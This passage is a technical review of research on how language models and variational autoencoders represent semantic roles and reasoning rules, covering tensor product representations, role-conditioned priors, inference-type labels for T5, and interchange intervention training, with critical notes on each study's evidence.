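The scheme uses a lot of numbers. Exact unbinding requires that no role vector be a linear combination of the others, so two-dimensional role vectors allow only two roles, and adding the predicate as a third requires a third dimension. The size of the grid is the filler's dimension times the role's, so 64-dimensional fillers and roles need a grid of 4,096 numbers. Smolensky also described approximate unbinding, which fits more roles into the same space but introduces some error.

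### Filler-role products in ordinary language models

Zhang and McCoy (this Zhang is not the author of the Manchester thesis) argue that ordinary language models already store sentences in this way. Their hypothesis is that a hidden state h is approximately a tensor product grid, written out as one long list and passed through a linear map:

$$h\approx W\,\text{vec}(E)+b$$

They chose the fillers and roles by hand, then trained W, b and the filler and role vectors to reproduce the hidden states of a frozen model. The sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, the formula explained more than 60% of the variance in the hidden state at the final full stop. It explained more than 90% for three embedding models, which are trained specifically to represent a text as one vector.

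Zhang and McCoy also tested the formula by intervening on the models' hidden states. After "the linguist will see the student", the models had to complete "the student will be seen by the", where the right answer is "linguist". Researchers can change the answer to "actor" by copying in a hidden state from the matching prompt about an actor. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the replacement state by swapping one filler in the formula. Across all layers and positions, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.9998 or higher in each language model.

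This is good evidence that these models distinguish the subject from the object and use the distinction, but weaker evidence for the tensor product itself. In the intervention experiments, each filler vector has 128 numbers and the vocabulary has only 82 words, so W could in principle assign an unrelated vector to every pairing of a word with a position. A close fit therefore shows that the contributions add up, but not that each one is a product of a word and a role. In a more direct, exploratory test, Zhang and McCoy left some filler-role pairs out of the training data and report that the formula generalised to them. The roles are also grammatical, and the subject of an active sentence like these is always the agent, so the fit does not show whether the model represents subjects or agents.

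If ordinary models already bind fillers to roles, a model designed around roles has to separate them more cleanly than an ordinary model does.

### An autoencoder with roles in its loss

Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Quasi-symbolic Semantic Geometry over Transformer-based Variational AutoEncoder*, use tensor product notation to describe a sentence's meaning as a combination of role-content pairs, such as ARG0-animals and ARG1-oxygen. Their network compresses each sentence into a vector of only 32 numbers, without computing the tensor product of each role and its content.

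The network is a variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder turns a sentence into one point. A variational one turns it into a bell curve for each coordinate, with a mean and a spread, and training draws the vector z at random from those curves. Since the decoder has to rebuild the sentence from any likely draw, nearby points tend to decode to similar sentences. The loss also includes a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, for curves that differ from a reference curve known as the prior. If both curves have a spread of 1, the penalty for a coordinate with mean μ and prior mean m is

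$$\text{KL}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-m)^2$$

In most models m is 0, so placing a sentence at 2 on some coordinate costs 2, and placing it at 0 costs nothing.

Zhang and colleagues started from Optimus, an earlier variational autoencoder with BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, and small networks turn its summary vector into the means and spreads. GPT-2 then generates the sentence word by word. At every layer, each word can attend to the words before it and to one extra position supplied by z.

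A decoder can learn to ignore that position. GPT-2 predicts fairly well from the preceding words alone, and the KL penalty is smallest when the encoder gives every sentence the same curves, so training can end with a z that carries no information. This is called KL vanishing. Zhang and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey of autoencoders that the way Optimus connects z to GPT-2 can make it worse.

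For the role-based model, Zhang and colleagues made the prior depend on the sentence's sequence of roles, r. For "animals require oxygen for survival", r is ARG0, verb, ARG1, purpose. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,r)}\big[\log p(x\mid z,r)\big]+\beta\sum_i\max\big[\lambda,\ \text{KL}\big(q(z_i\mid x,r)\,\|\,p(z_i\mid r)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the sentence x, and q denotes the encoder's distributions. The rest is the penalty, summed over the coordinates of z. Both β and λ help prevent KL vanishing. The weight β rises from 0 to 1 in repeated cycles, so the penalty is periodically weak. The threshold λ sets a floor for each coordinate's penalty, and shrinking the penalty below that floor does not improve the objective further.

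Suppose the network learns a prior mean of 2 on some coordinate for the sequence ARG0, verb, ARG1. The encoder can then place sentences with those roles at 2 without a penalty, so the pattern of roles can shape the space. The prior doesn't depend on which words fill the roles. It is the same for "animals require oxygen" and "rabbits eat plants", and no term in the loss pulls together the sentences that have "animals" as ARG0. If those sentences do end up together, it is probably because the decoder has to reconstruct the word "animals", as it would in an autoencoder trained without role labels.

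The training sentences come from two collections of elementary science explanations, WorldTree (11,430 sentences) and EntailmentBank (5,134), with duplicates removed. They average nine or ten words. An automatic tool labelled the roles and found an ARG1 in 98.5% of the sentences but an ARG0 in only 32%, partly because many explanations have the form "a bird is a kind of animal", where "a bird" counts as ARG1.

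### One cone for each role and its content

According to Zhang and colleagues, a sentence lies where the convex cones of all its role-content pairs intersect. Tensor products illustrate this in an ideal case. The grids from which ARG0's unbinding vector recovers a positive multiple of (1, 2), the vector for "animals", form a convex cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another such grid. The grid for "animals require oxygen" lies in both this cone and the one for "oxygen as ARG1". The autoencoder's loss does not impose this shape on its 32-dimensional latent space, so whether the cones exist there is an empirical question.

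One kind of evidence is arithmetic on sentence vectors. Zhang and colleagues added the vectors of "animals require food for survival" and "animals require warmth for survival" and decoded points near the sum. The results included "animals eat plants" and "animals produce milk", which keep the shared ARG0. When they subtracted "the water is warm" from "water vapor is invisible", they got sentences about quartz and igneous rocks. This fits the theory, since a cone is closed under addition but not under subtraction. However, in a thesis that includes a version of this study, Zhang acknowledges that for some pairs of role and content, fewer than half of the sums keep the shared content, and suggests that this is because too few sentences in the corpus share those pairs.

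Regions of many other shapes would give similar results, because any convex region contains the midpoint between two of its members. Unlike other convex regions, a cone also contains every positive multiple of each vector in it. Half or three times the vector for "animals require food" should therefore still decode to a sentence with "animals" as ARG0. Sums test this only indirectly, and Zhang and colleagues report no experiment that rescales a single sentence's vector.

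### From "causes" to "means"

For more deliberate edits, Zhang and colleagues use guided traversal, which relies on a decision tree, a classifier made of yes-or-no checks. Each check compares one coordinate with a threshold, for example whether coordinate 21 is at most −0.035. The answers determine which branches to follow to reach a label.

To change "causes" to "means", they encode the sentences that have either verb as their predicate and train a tree to tell the two groups apart. They find the shortest path in the tree between a "causes" label and a "means" label. Then they encode a starting sentence and follow the path, changing one coordinate at a time so that the checks come out the way they would for "means". After each change they decode the vector. These are some of the 15 changes in one of their examples:

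| Change | Coordinate | Decoded sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | fire causes chemical change |
| 1 | 6 | fire causes chemical changes |
| 3 | 2 | fire can cause harm to plants |
| 4 | 27 | smoke can cause harm to organisms |
| 7 | 8 | fire destroys material |
| 8 | 1 | fire means chemical change |
| 9 | 14 | waste means igneous metal |
| 10 | 6 | combustion means burning |
| 13 | 0 | fire is formed by thermal expansion |
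| 14 | 18 | fire chemical means chemical energy |
| 15 | 3 | fire is corrosive |

The eighth sentence is the edit a designer would want, because only the predicate has changed. But the path continues and ends at a sentence with the predicate "is". Zhang and colleagues explain that sentences with "is" are scattered widely through the latent space and overlap heavily with those that have "means". Along the path, "fire" also becomes "smoke", "waste" and "combustion", and the effect changes from chemical change to harm and back. In the opposite direction, starting from "winter means cold environmental temperature", the new verb first appears in "drought causes natural disasters", where the subject has changed too.

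The edit changed "causes" to "means" in 71 of 100 sentences, so the decoder uses what z encodes about the predicate. But this count leaves out the other roles, so "waste means igneous metal" would still be a success. A measure of how well the roles are separated would include only sentences whose arguments also stayed the same. Without a comparison to a simpler edit, such as adding the average "means" vector minus the average "causes" vector, it's also hard to judge how much the tree contributes.

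The success rate doesn't show that the latent space contains cones, either. Checks on single coordinates divide the space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, one check is whether coordinate 10 is at most −1.11. A vector with −1.2 there passes, but at half its length it has −0.6 and fails. A cone would contain both vectors, so the box is not a cone. The traversal would work equally well if the space contained no cones.

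### How separate the regions are

Zhang and colleagues also use the trees' classification scores to measure the space's geometry. They call accuracy "separation", and they call recall (the share of a class's members that the tree finds) "density".

| Distinction | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate: "causes" or "means" | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| ARG1: "water" or "something" | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Structure: conditional or atomic sentence | 0.58 | 0.55 |

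An atomic sentence makes a single statement, such as "something contains sunlight", while a conditional one has the form "if ... then". Zhang and colleagues say they chose the categories so that the classes would be balanced in training, so always guessing the same class should give an accuracy of about 0.50. An accuracy of 0.58 is only slightly better. This is surprising because the two structures have different role sequences, and the new prior depends only on the role sequence. The tree may be part of the reason, since it checks one coordinate at a time and can miss a difference spread over many. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the sentence vectors by proximity instead, "if ... then" sentences characterised two of the 20 groups.

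The 0.95 for ARG1 is difficult to interpret, even though it looks like the best result. If the tree misses 52% of a class but is wrong on only 5% of all sentences, that class can make up at most about a tenth of the sentences. A classifier that never predicted the class would then be right at least 90% of the time. The classes behind this score therefore cannot have been balanced, even if the training classes were, and most of the 0.95 could come from the larger class. Only the predicate scores are both high and consistent with two classes of similar size.

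Zhang and colleagues also plotted the latent vectors with t-SNE, a method that places points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. In the plots of the original sentences, the role-content pairs were not well separated. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of data, generated additional points around each sentence, and kept only those that decoded to the same role-content pair. The new plots show clear clusters, but the filter removes points that would reveal an overlap, such as a point near an "animal" sentence that decodes to a "plant" sentence. The proportion of discarded points would be more informative about the regions than the clusters are, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it. They acknowledge as a limitation that the role-content regions still overlap significantly.

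Even clean clusters might reflect a word's position or the sentence pattern rather than its semantic role. One plot separates "animal" as ARG0, ARG1 and ARG2, so the word alone can't explain the separation. But in this corpus, each role tends to occur in a particular position and sentence pattern. For example, "animals" starts sentences about what animals need, while "animal" as ARG2 typically ends sentences like "a bird is a kind of animal". Passives such as "oxygen is required by animals" would help distinguish these explanations, because they separate role from position. Zhang and colleagues note that they studied only explanatory sentences and that the results may not hold for other text.

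All these results come from the model with role labels. The study's largest gap is that neither the main text nor the appendix reports results for the same autoencoder trained on the same sentences without the labels, so we can't tell how much of the geometry the labels produced.

### Autoencoders with and without role labels

Zhang's thesis contains a comparison of this kind, although for a different design. It adds an invertible neural network to an autoencoder of BERT and GPT-2 whose weights no longer change. This network is a reversible function, so a designer can map a sentence's vector into a new space, edit it there, map it back and decode it. The network is reversible because each of its layers splits the vector in two, leaves one half unchanged, and uses that half to rescale and shift the other. For a vector (a, b), a layer computes

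$$(a,\,b)\mapsto\big(a,\ b\,e^{s(a)}+t(a)\big)$$

where s and t can be any functions. Since a is still available afterwards, one can calculate s(a) and t(a) again and undo the change to b.

Zhang trained this network in two ways. Without labels, training moves the sentence vectors as a whole towards a standard normal distribution. With labels, it pulls each sentence vector towards the centre of its role-content group, such as ARG0-animal, and gives the distribution around that centre a variance of 0.4 instead of 1. Unlike the role sequences in the earlier model, these labels identify role-content pairs directly. But the loss uses only one centre per sentence, even though a sentence like "animals require food" belongs to several groups.

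Three standard classifiers then predicted the content of a role from the vectors. The options were *human*, *animal*, *plant* and *something* for ARG0, and *are*, *cause*, *is* and *require* for the predicate. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Role | Classifier | Plain Optimus | Invertible network, no labels | Invertible network, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARG0 | Nearest neighbours | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.979 |
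| ARG0 | Naive Bayes | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| ARG0 | Support vector machine | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Predicate | Nearest neighbours | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.922 |
| Predicate | Naive Bayes | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Predicate | Support vector machine | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.910 |

The labelled network is best in every row, but plain Optimus is within one point of it in three of the six rows and never more than 4.4 points behind. Most of the grouping by role and content was there without any labels, as one would expect if it comes from rebuilding the words. The test also favoured the labelled network, since its training pulled the sentences towards the same groups that the classifiers were then used to identify.

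The data may make all three models look better than they would on natural text. Zhang enlarged each group by averaging the vectors of two sentences that shared a role-content pair, perturbing the average, decoding it, and keeping the new sentence only if it still contained the pair. For the predicate "require", this would add only decoded sentences that still contained "require", which are probably the easier cases.

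Labels helped less when Zhang looked at decoded sentences. In one test, he mapped 100 vectors for each ARG0 group back from the new space and counted how many of the resulting sentences kept the right content. The network without labels averaged 96.5% over the four groups, and the labelled network averaged 95%. Both scored lowest on "animal", at 89% and 86% respectively.

Interpolation gave better results for the labelled network. Zhang drew a straight line between the vectors of "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive" and decoded points along it. Optimus replaced the verb "require" with "produce", "convert", "make" and "eat" at various points, while the labelled network kept "require" in every sentence. Across 200 pairs of sentences that shared a role-content pair, the labelled network preserved that pair more often than Optimus did, especially when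 it was a predicate.

He also measured how smooth such paths are by dividing the distance in meaning between the two end sentences by the total distance covered along the path, so detours lower the score. The labelled network averaged 0.282 and Optimus 0.220. But the plain autoencoder of BERT and GPT-2, which has no invertible network and uses no labels, scored 0.259, so more than half of the improvement over Optimus required neither.

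The thesis also explores designs that use more than one vector per sentence. The two-encoder model keeps the parse tree in a separate vector, which leaves more of the original vector for the words. T5VQVAE keeps a vector for every token and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. A designer can then change the entry at "animals" directly, without finding a region for "animals as ARG0" in a space of whole sentences. The entry may still carry information about the rest of the sentence, since the encoder's vector for "animals" depends on the words around it.

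## Inference types as labels on reasoning steps

Role labels mark the role of "animals" in "animals require oxygen". Drawing a conclusion from two such sentences also requires choosing a step, such as replacing a phrase or joining the sentences. Zhang and colleagues named each kind of step and tested whether models draw better conclusions when given the name along with the premises.

### Substitution as an operation on graphs

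Most of the types are operations on Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs. An AMR graph represents a sentence as concepts joined by labelled arrows, starting from one root concept. It uses PropBank's numbered roles and omits articles, tense and word order, so "animals require oxygen" and "oxygen is required by animals" have the same graph. It also has no node for "is". In "a scar is an acquired characteristic", the root is "characteristic", and a "domain" arrow points from it to "scar".

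Zhang and colleagues illustrate argument substitution with this step:

- Premise 1: a scar on the knee is a kind of scar
- Premise 2: a scar is an acquired characteristic
- Conclusion: a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic

In simplified form, the graph of the second premise is

(characteristic :ARG1-of acquire :domain scar)

where ":ARG1-of acquire" means that the characteristic is the thing acquired. The first premise contains a larger piece, (scar :location knee), and links it to "scar". The substitution removes "scar" from the second graph and puts the larger piece in its place:

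(characteristic :ARG1-of acquire :domain (scar :location knee))

This is the graph of the conclusion. The rest of the second premise stays the same.

The operation doesn't check whether the new phrase is narrower or wider than the old one. For example, if the first premise stays the same and the second is "a scar on the knee is painful", the same kind of replacement produces "a scar is painful", which doesn't follow.

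AMR is only a tool for defining the labels. The models receive the sentences and the name of the inference type as text, never a graph.

### What the types cover

Zhang and colleagues labelled 5,134 steps from EntailmentBank, each with two premises and a conclusion.

| Inference type | Share | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Frame substitution | 20% | Replace a verb together with its arguments |
| Argument substitution | 19% | Replace one argument |
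| Argument insertion | 18% | Attach an argument from one premise to the other |
| Conditional frame insertion or substitution | 12% | Apply an "if ... then" premise to the other premise |
| Frame conjunction | 6% | Join the premises with "and" or "or" |
| Predicate substitution | 5% | Replace a verb |
| Argument or predicate generalisation | 1% | Put one thing in the class of another that shares a property |
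| Example | 0.9% | State an example, using the word "example" |
| If-then | 0.8% | State a conditional that neither premise contains |
| Property inheritance | 0.4% | Give a thing a property of its material |
| Others | 16% | No consistent operation |

The three main kinds of substitution make up 44% of the steps, close to the original annotators' figure. "Others" contains steps that need outside knowledge or follow no regular pattern. One such step goes from "spiral is a kind of shape" and "galaxies can be classified by shape" to "spiral galaxy is a type of galaxy". The "example" and "if-then" types depend on the wording of the conclusion and correspond to no graph operation, so the graph operations cover about 81% of the corpus.

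A type can also describe a step that is invalid in form. In the example of generalisation, the premise is that rock and granite are both hard materials, and the conclusion is that granite is a kind of rock. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, because steel is also a hard material but is not a kind of rock.

An automatic parser produced the graphs. One annotator assigned the labels, and a second checked and refined them over two rounds, so there is no measure of how often two independent annotators would agree. Under their written procedure, the annotator finds the premise most similar to the conclusion and looks at what changed. If the two differ by only one verb, for instance, the type is predicate substitution.

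The label therefore contains information about the correct answer, at most about 2.8 bits per step given the shares in the table. That is a little less than the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Some labels reveal quite a lot. For instance, the label "example" means that the conclusion contains the word "example". A model that receives the label during testing should do better for this reason alone, even if it has no separate representation of substitution or conjunction.

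### Labels in the encoder and the decoder

Most of the experiments use T5, a Transformer from Google with two parts. The encoder processes both premises, and the decoder writes the conclusion one token at a time while attending to the encoder's final hidden states. Zhang and colleagues describe the process as

$$P(c\mid p_1,p_2,\pi)=P(c\mid z)\,P(z\mid p_1,p_2,\pi)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the premises, c is the conclusion, π is the inference type and z is the latent representation from which the decoder works. (The formula treats z as fixed by the input. If z could take several values, one would have to sum over them.) Since π appears only in the second factor, the formula says that the encoder performs the step and the decoder puts the result into words. Zhang and colleagues call this claim Proposition 1.

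To test it, they added the phrase "the inference type is", followed by the type's name, in one of three places: before the premises in the encoder, before the conclusion in the decoder, or after the conclusion in the decoder. The table gives BLEU and then the test loss. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences with the reference conclusion on a scale from 0 to 1.

| T5 version | No label | Encoder | Decoder, before conclusion | Decoder, after conclusion |
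|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Base | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.49 |
| Large | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.68 |

The encoder label gives the best BLEU at every size, although the largest model gains only 0.02. Both decoder labels raise the loss for the largest T5, and they raise it from 1.34 to about 7 for Flan-T5 large, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. These results contradict Zhang and colleagues' statement that labels always lower the loss.

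A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better conclusions. In T5-base, putting the inference-type label after the conclusion lowers the loss from 0.61 to 0.49, but BLEU falls from 0.57 to 0.46. The loss probably drops because the decoder is also scored on the words "the inference type is", which are identical every time and easy to predict.

Proposition 1 is harder to establish than the table suggests. The decoder can attend to a label in the encoder's input while it writes every word, so the decoder could carry out the inference step itself. A label placed after the conclusion can help a left-to-right decoder write that conclusion only through its effect on training. If the decoder has to generate the label before the conclusion during testing, the label gives it no new information. The encoder label might therefore do best because it gives the model the most usable information. Optimus,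 the variational autoencoder, is also a counterexample in the same set of results. Its BLEU is 0.07 without a label, 0.09 with an encoder label and about 0.25 with either decoder label.

Labels also help models that receive no further training. Zhang and colleagues prompted seven models with the name and a short description of the inference type, and BLEU rose for all seven. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 0.47 to 0.52, and Llama 3 70B from 0.44 to 0.51. Adding ten solved examples of the same type raised the scores to 0.53 and 0.54. These prompts also reveal something about the answer, and because the researchers didn't test examples without the type, we can't tell how much of the extra gain came from the examples themselves and how much from the type.

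### Changing the label

A better test of control keeps the premises fixed and changes only the label. Zhang and colleagues did this with "blacktop is made of asphalt concrete" and "asphalt has a smooth surface". T5-base, with the label in the encoder, produced these conclusions:

| Label | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Property inheritance | blacktop has a smooth surface |
| Frame conjunction | asphalt and blacktop have the same surface |
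| If-then | if the asphalt has a smooth surface then the blacktop will have a smooth surface |
| Argument substitution | the blacktop is made of smooth surface |
| Generalisation | a blacktop is a kind of asphalt |

The form of the conclusion follows the label, so the model uses the label. But the last two conclusions are wrong or make no sense. Given premises that pumpkins and fruit both contain seeds, and the label for frame substitution, the model produces "fruit is a kind of pumpkin". Such errors occur partly because many premises don't support every type of step, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues give for presenting examples without a success rate.

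Zhang also ran an automatic evaluation in his thesis. He applied various types to each pair of test premises, generated conclusions with T5-base, and asked GPT-4o to judge them. GPT-4o rated 67% as consistent with the premises and 63% as matching the requested type. The share that met both conditions could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, because Zhang reports the two scores separately. He also gives no baseline for the second score, such as how often a conclusion generated without a label would match a randomly chosen type. He cautions that language models may be unreliable judges of logic and that his manual check was not systematic.

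### Editing the vectors directly

In the thesis, Zhang also tried making the substitution without a label, using T5VQVAE, the autoencoder that stores one codebook entry per token. The premises were "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal". Zhang replaced the vectors for "fish" in the second with those for "shark" from the first, and the decoder produced "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal".

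A text editor could have produced the same result, so the other example is more informative. Its premises are "to move something can mean to transfer something" and "flowing is a kind of movement for energy". After Zhang substituted the verb, the decoder produced "flowing is a kind of transfer of energy", changing "for" to "of" to suit the new noun. But a person chose which vectors to exchange, so the model did not select the inference, and the thesis gives only these two examples.

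When T5VQVAE draws the conclusion itself, it scores 0.46 BLEU, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary T5 of the same size and 0.35 for a T5 that compresses its input into a single vector of 768 numbers. Zhang trained this kind of sentence vector together with a classifier that predicts the inference type, and found that the types formed only partly separate clusters.

### A latent vector for the rule

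Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, designed an autoencoder specifically to separate rules in its latent space. They used three tasks:

| Task | Example rule | Input | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | differentiation | log(s/W), with variable s | 1/s |
| Syllogisms | AA1 | all apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits | all apples are fruits |
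| Explanations | argument substitution | the two premises about scars | a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic |

The mathematical data has seven operations and 28,000 examples. The other two tasks have about 5,000 examples each. The study reports 24 syllogistic patterns in its main text but 26 in its appendix, and ten explanatory types in the main text but eight in the appendix.

For each new problem, the BM25 search method finds the 12 solved problems that use the same rule and share the most words or symbols with the new one. A BERT encoder turns each solved problem into a latent vector of 32 numbers, and z is the average of these vectors. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, then uses z to write the conclusion. The researchers retrained all of the model's parameters for this purpose.

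The encoder that processes the solved problems is the posterior encoder, so called because it has access to conclusions. A second one, the prior encoder, receives only the rule's name and the new input. Training pulls the distributions from the two encoders together, and a linear classifier has to predict the rule from the prior encoder's vector. Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\pi,x,c\mid z)\big]+\beta\max\big[\lambda,\ \text{KL}\big(q(z\mid\pi,x,c)\,\|\,p(z\mid\pi,x)\big)\big]+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}}$$

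where x is the input, β and λ do the same job as in the role-based autoencoder, and the weight w controls how strongly training favours vectors that reveal the rule. This is an easy classification task, because the encoder's input already contains the rule's name. An encoder could satisfy the classifier by copying "differentiation" into z without representing how to differentiate anything.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of passing z to Qwen's attention. Attention scores a position's relevance by taking the dot product of that position's key vector k and a query vector q from the current position. The vectors it mixes are called values.

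The first method adds z to every key and value. As the formula stands, with the same z at every position, the addition to the keys has no effect. Each score becomes

$$q\cdot(k_j+z)=q\cdot k_j+q\cdot z$$

and softmax ignores an amount that is equal for all positions. The weights stay the same, and since they sum to one, the only change is that z joins the output. The second method supplies z as an extra position, as in Optimus.

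The third method adds z to the query, which can redirect attention. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and two earlier tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without the usual scaling, their scores of 1 and 0 give attention weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Adding z = (0, 2) changes the query to (1, 2) and the scores to 1 and 2, so the weights swap. A vector for "differentiation" could similarly direct attention to the variable that matters for the derivative.

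### The argument from gradients

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that training with rule labels will separate the rules. It concerns gradients. The gradient of an output lists how much that output would change for a small change in each parameter. If f is the encoder's output, a small training step on example A changes the output for example B by roughly

$$\Delta f(B)\approx-\eta\,e_A\,\nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B)$$

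where η is the step size and e_A reflects the error on A. The dot product of the gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. When it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal, and the step on A leaves B unchanged. If all differentiation examples have gradients orthogonal to those of all integration examples, training on one operation doesn't disturb the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each rule has its own part of the parameter space and, as a result, its own region of the latent space.

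The formula is a sound approximation for a single small step. It describes the whole of training only if the kernel stays nearly constant, which the theory derives for infinitely wide networks. Zhang acknowledges this gap between theory and practice in his thesis.

The orthogonality is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues say that gradients for different rules will tend to point in different directions, and that under "idealised training", with distinct enough data and a large enough network, they will barely overlap. But differentiation and integration use the same notation, so a model may well share parameters between them.

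The final step, from parameters to regions, doesn't follow even when the gradients are perfectly orthogonal. Take an encoder with two parameters and the output

$$f=w_1u_1+w_2u_2$$

If every example of one rule has the input u = (1, 0) and every example of the other has (0, 1), the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. But if both parameters equal 3, the output is 3 for both rules, so they occupy the same point in the latent space.

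Measurement is therefore needed to show whether the rules occupy separate regions. Zhang and colleagues plotted the similarity of gradients between rules at classifier weights of 1.0 and 0.1. At 1.0, most similarities between different rules were close to zero, and the sentence vectors formed clusters by rule. At 0.1, the gradients overlapped more and the clusters disappeared. So supervision separates the rules, as expected, since the loss rewards that separation.

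They also report that Qwen's feed-forward layers separate the mathematical operations better than its attention layers do. They measure this by summing the similarities between examples of the same rule, but that sum would also be high if all rules had similar gradients.

### Accuracy with and without separation

The base model in the table is Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on the same tasks without a latent vector. Scores are accuracies, except for explanations, where the study reports only BLEU.

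| Where z enters | Training | Mathematics | Mathematics, new variables | Syllogisms | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no z | fine-tuned | 0.380 | 0.019 | 0.70 | 0.657 |
| Added to keys and values | no learned prior | 0.529 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 0.613 |
| Added to keys and values | weight 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.019 | 0.09 | 0.262 |
| Added to keys and values | weight 1.0 | 0.213 | 0.016 | 0.00 | 0.205 |
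| Extra position | no learned prior | 0.419 | 0.020 | 0.33 | 0.631 |
| Extra position | weight 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.019 | 0.85 | 0.599 |
| Extra position | weight 1.0 | 0.230 | 0.019 | 0.00 | 0.602 |
| Added to query | no learned prior | 0.389 | 0.020 | 0.92 | 0.645 |
| Added to query | weight 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.019 | 0.86 | 0.622 |
| Added to query | weight 1.0 | 0.506 | 0.021 | 0.33 | 0.612 |

Adding z to the query with a classifier weight of 0.5 gives the best mathematical result, raising accuracy from 0.38 to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a query containing the rule retrieves stored information more effectively. However, the advantage depends on training with a learned prior. Without one, the same method scores 0.39, while adding z to the keys and values scores 0.53.

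The study's "prior=False" rows are for an autoencoder without a trainable prior, according to the thesis. This setting removes the prior encoder and presumably the classifier, which works from that encoder's vector, but keeps the search for similar problems. The 12 solved problems still come with their rule's name, so the model still has rule information. Because these rows differ from the weighted rows in both the learned prior and the classifier, the gain from 0.39 to 0.66 can't be credited to the classifier alone.

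Mathematical accuracy depends heavily on the similar problems. When Zhang and colleagues trained the three versions that have no learned prior on randomly chosen examples instead, accuracy fell to 0.06 for keys and values, 0.24 for the extra position and 0.30 for the query, all below the base model's 0.38. The researchers also tested the base model with the same solved problems in its prompt, and its accuracy was 0.06. However, the model kept writing further examples after its answer, and they scored the output without trimming it, so this result doesn't show how much the solved problems could have helped without an autoencoder.

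On syllogisms, query injection scores 0.92 without the learned prior, 0.86 at weight 0.5 and 0.33 at weight 1.0. The reported accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of 100 items. If so, the first two scores differ by six syllogisms, which could be chance. The drop to 0.33 is far too large to be chance and leaves the model well below the base model's 0.70. Weight 1.0 also produced the clean clusters, so pressure to separate the rules can evidently damage a model's ability to apply them.

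No version beats the base model on explanations, the only task that uses the AMR-based inference types. The closest version scores 0.645 and has no learned prior. These results suggest that separating the linguistically defined types did not help on the task they were designed for, though BLEU may miss some correct conclusions that are worded differently.

The new-variable test applies the same operations to expressions with different symbols. A person who can differentiate log(s/W) with respect to s can also differentiate log(t/K) with respect to t, since the rule doesn't depend on the letters. The base model gets about 2% of these problems right, and so does every version of the autoencoder, including the one that scores 66% on familiar variables. Separating the rules therefore doesn't ensure that a model can apply them to new symbols.

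Zhang and colleagues define a rule as a memorised input-output pattern and state that they did not set out to study how rules combine or generalise. By their definition, a model can have a well-separated rule for differentiation and still be unable to differentiate an expression with new variables. They also found that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B declined with more than 2,000 training examples per operation, which they attribute to the model's reliance on retrieving memorised examples.

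## Assigning a category to a named part of the model

Zhang and colleagues' classifier separated inference rules in the latent space, but each rule's location still resulted from training. A designer can instead choose a location in advance and train the model to represent the category there. One way is to swap chosen activations between two inputs and train the network to respond as a small symbolic program would. Another is to add a layer in which every category has its own unit.

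### Training on swapped values

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training. The designer writes a causal model, which is a set of named variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The designer then aligns each variable with a set of numbers in the network. Training runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies the aligned numbers from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. The target output is the one the causal model gives after the same swap.

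For a variable V aligned with the numbers Π(V), the loss is

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{C},b,s,V),\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{N},b,s,\Pi(V))\Big)$$

where C is the causal model, N is the network, and IntInv gives the output for base b when the variable has the value it takes for source s. If b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the term is the ordinary prediction error. If the whole loss is zero, every swap has the same effect in the network as in the causal model. Real networks rarely get there, so Geiger and colleagues report the percentage of swaps for which the outputs match, called interchange intervention accuracy.

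They use a tiny network that computes "and" to show why correct answers aren't enough. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden numbers:

$$v_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2\qquad v_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$$

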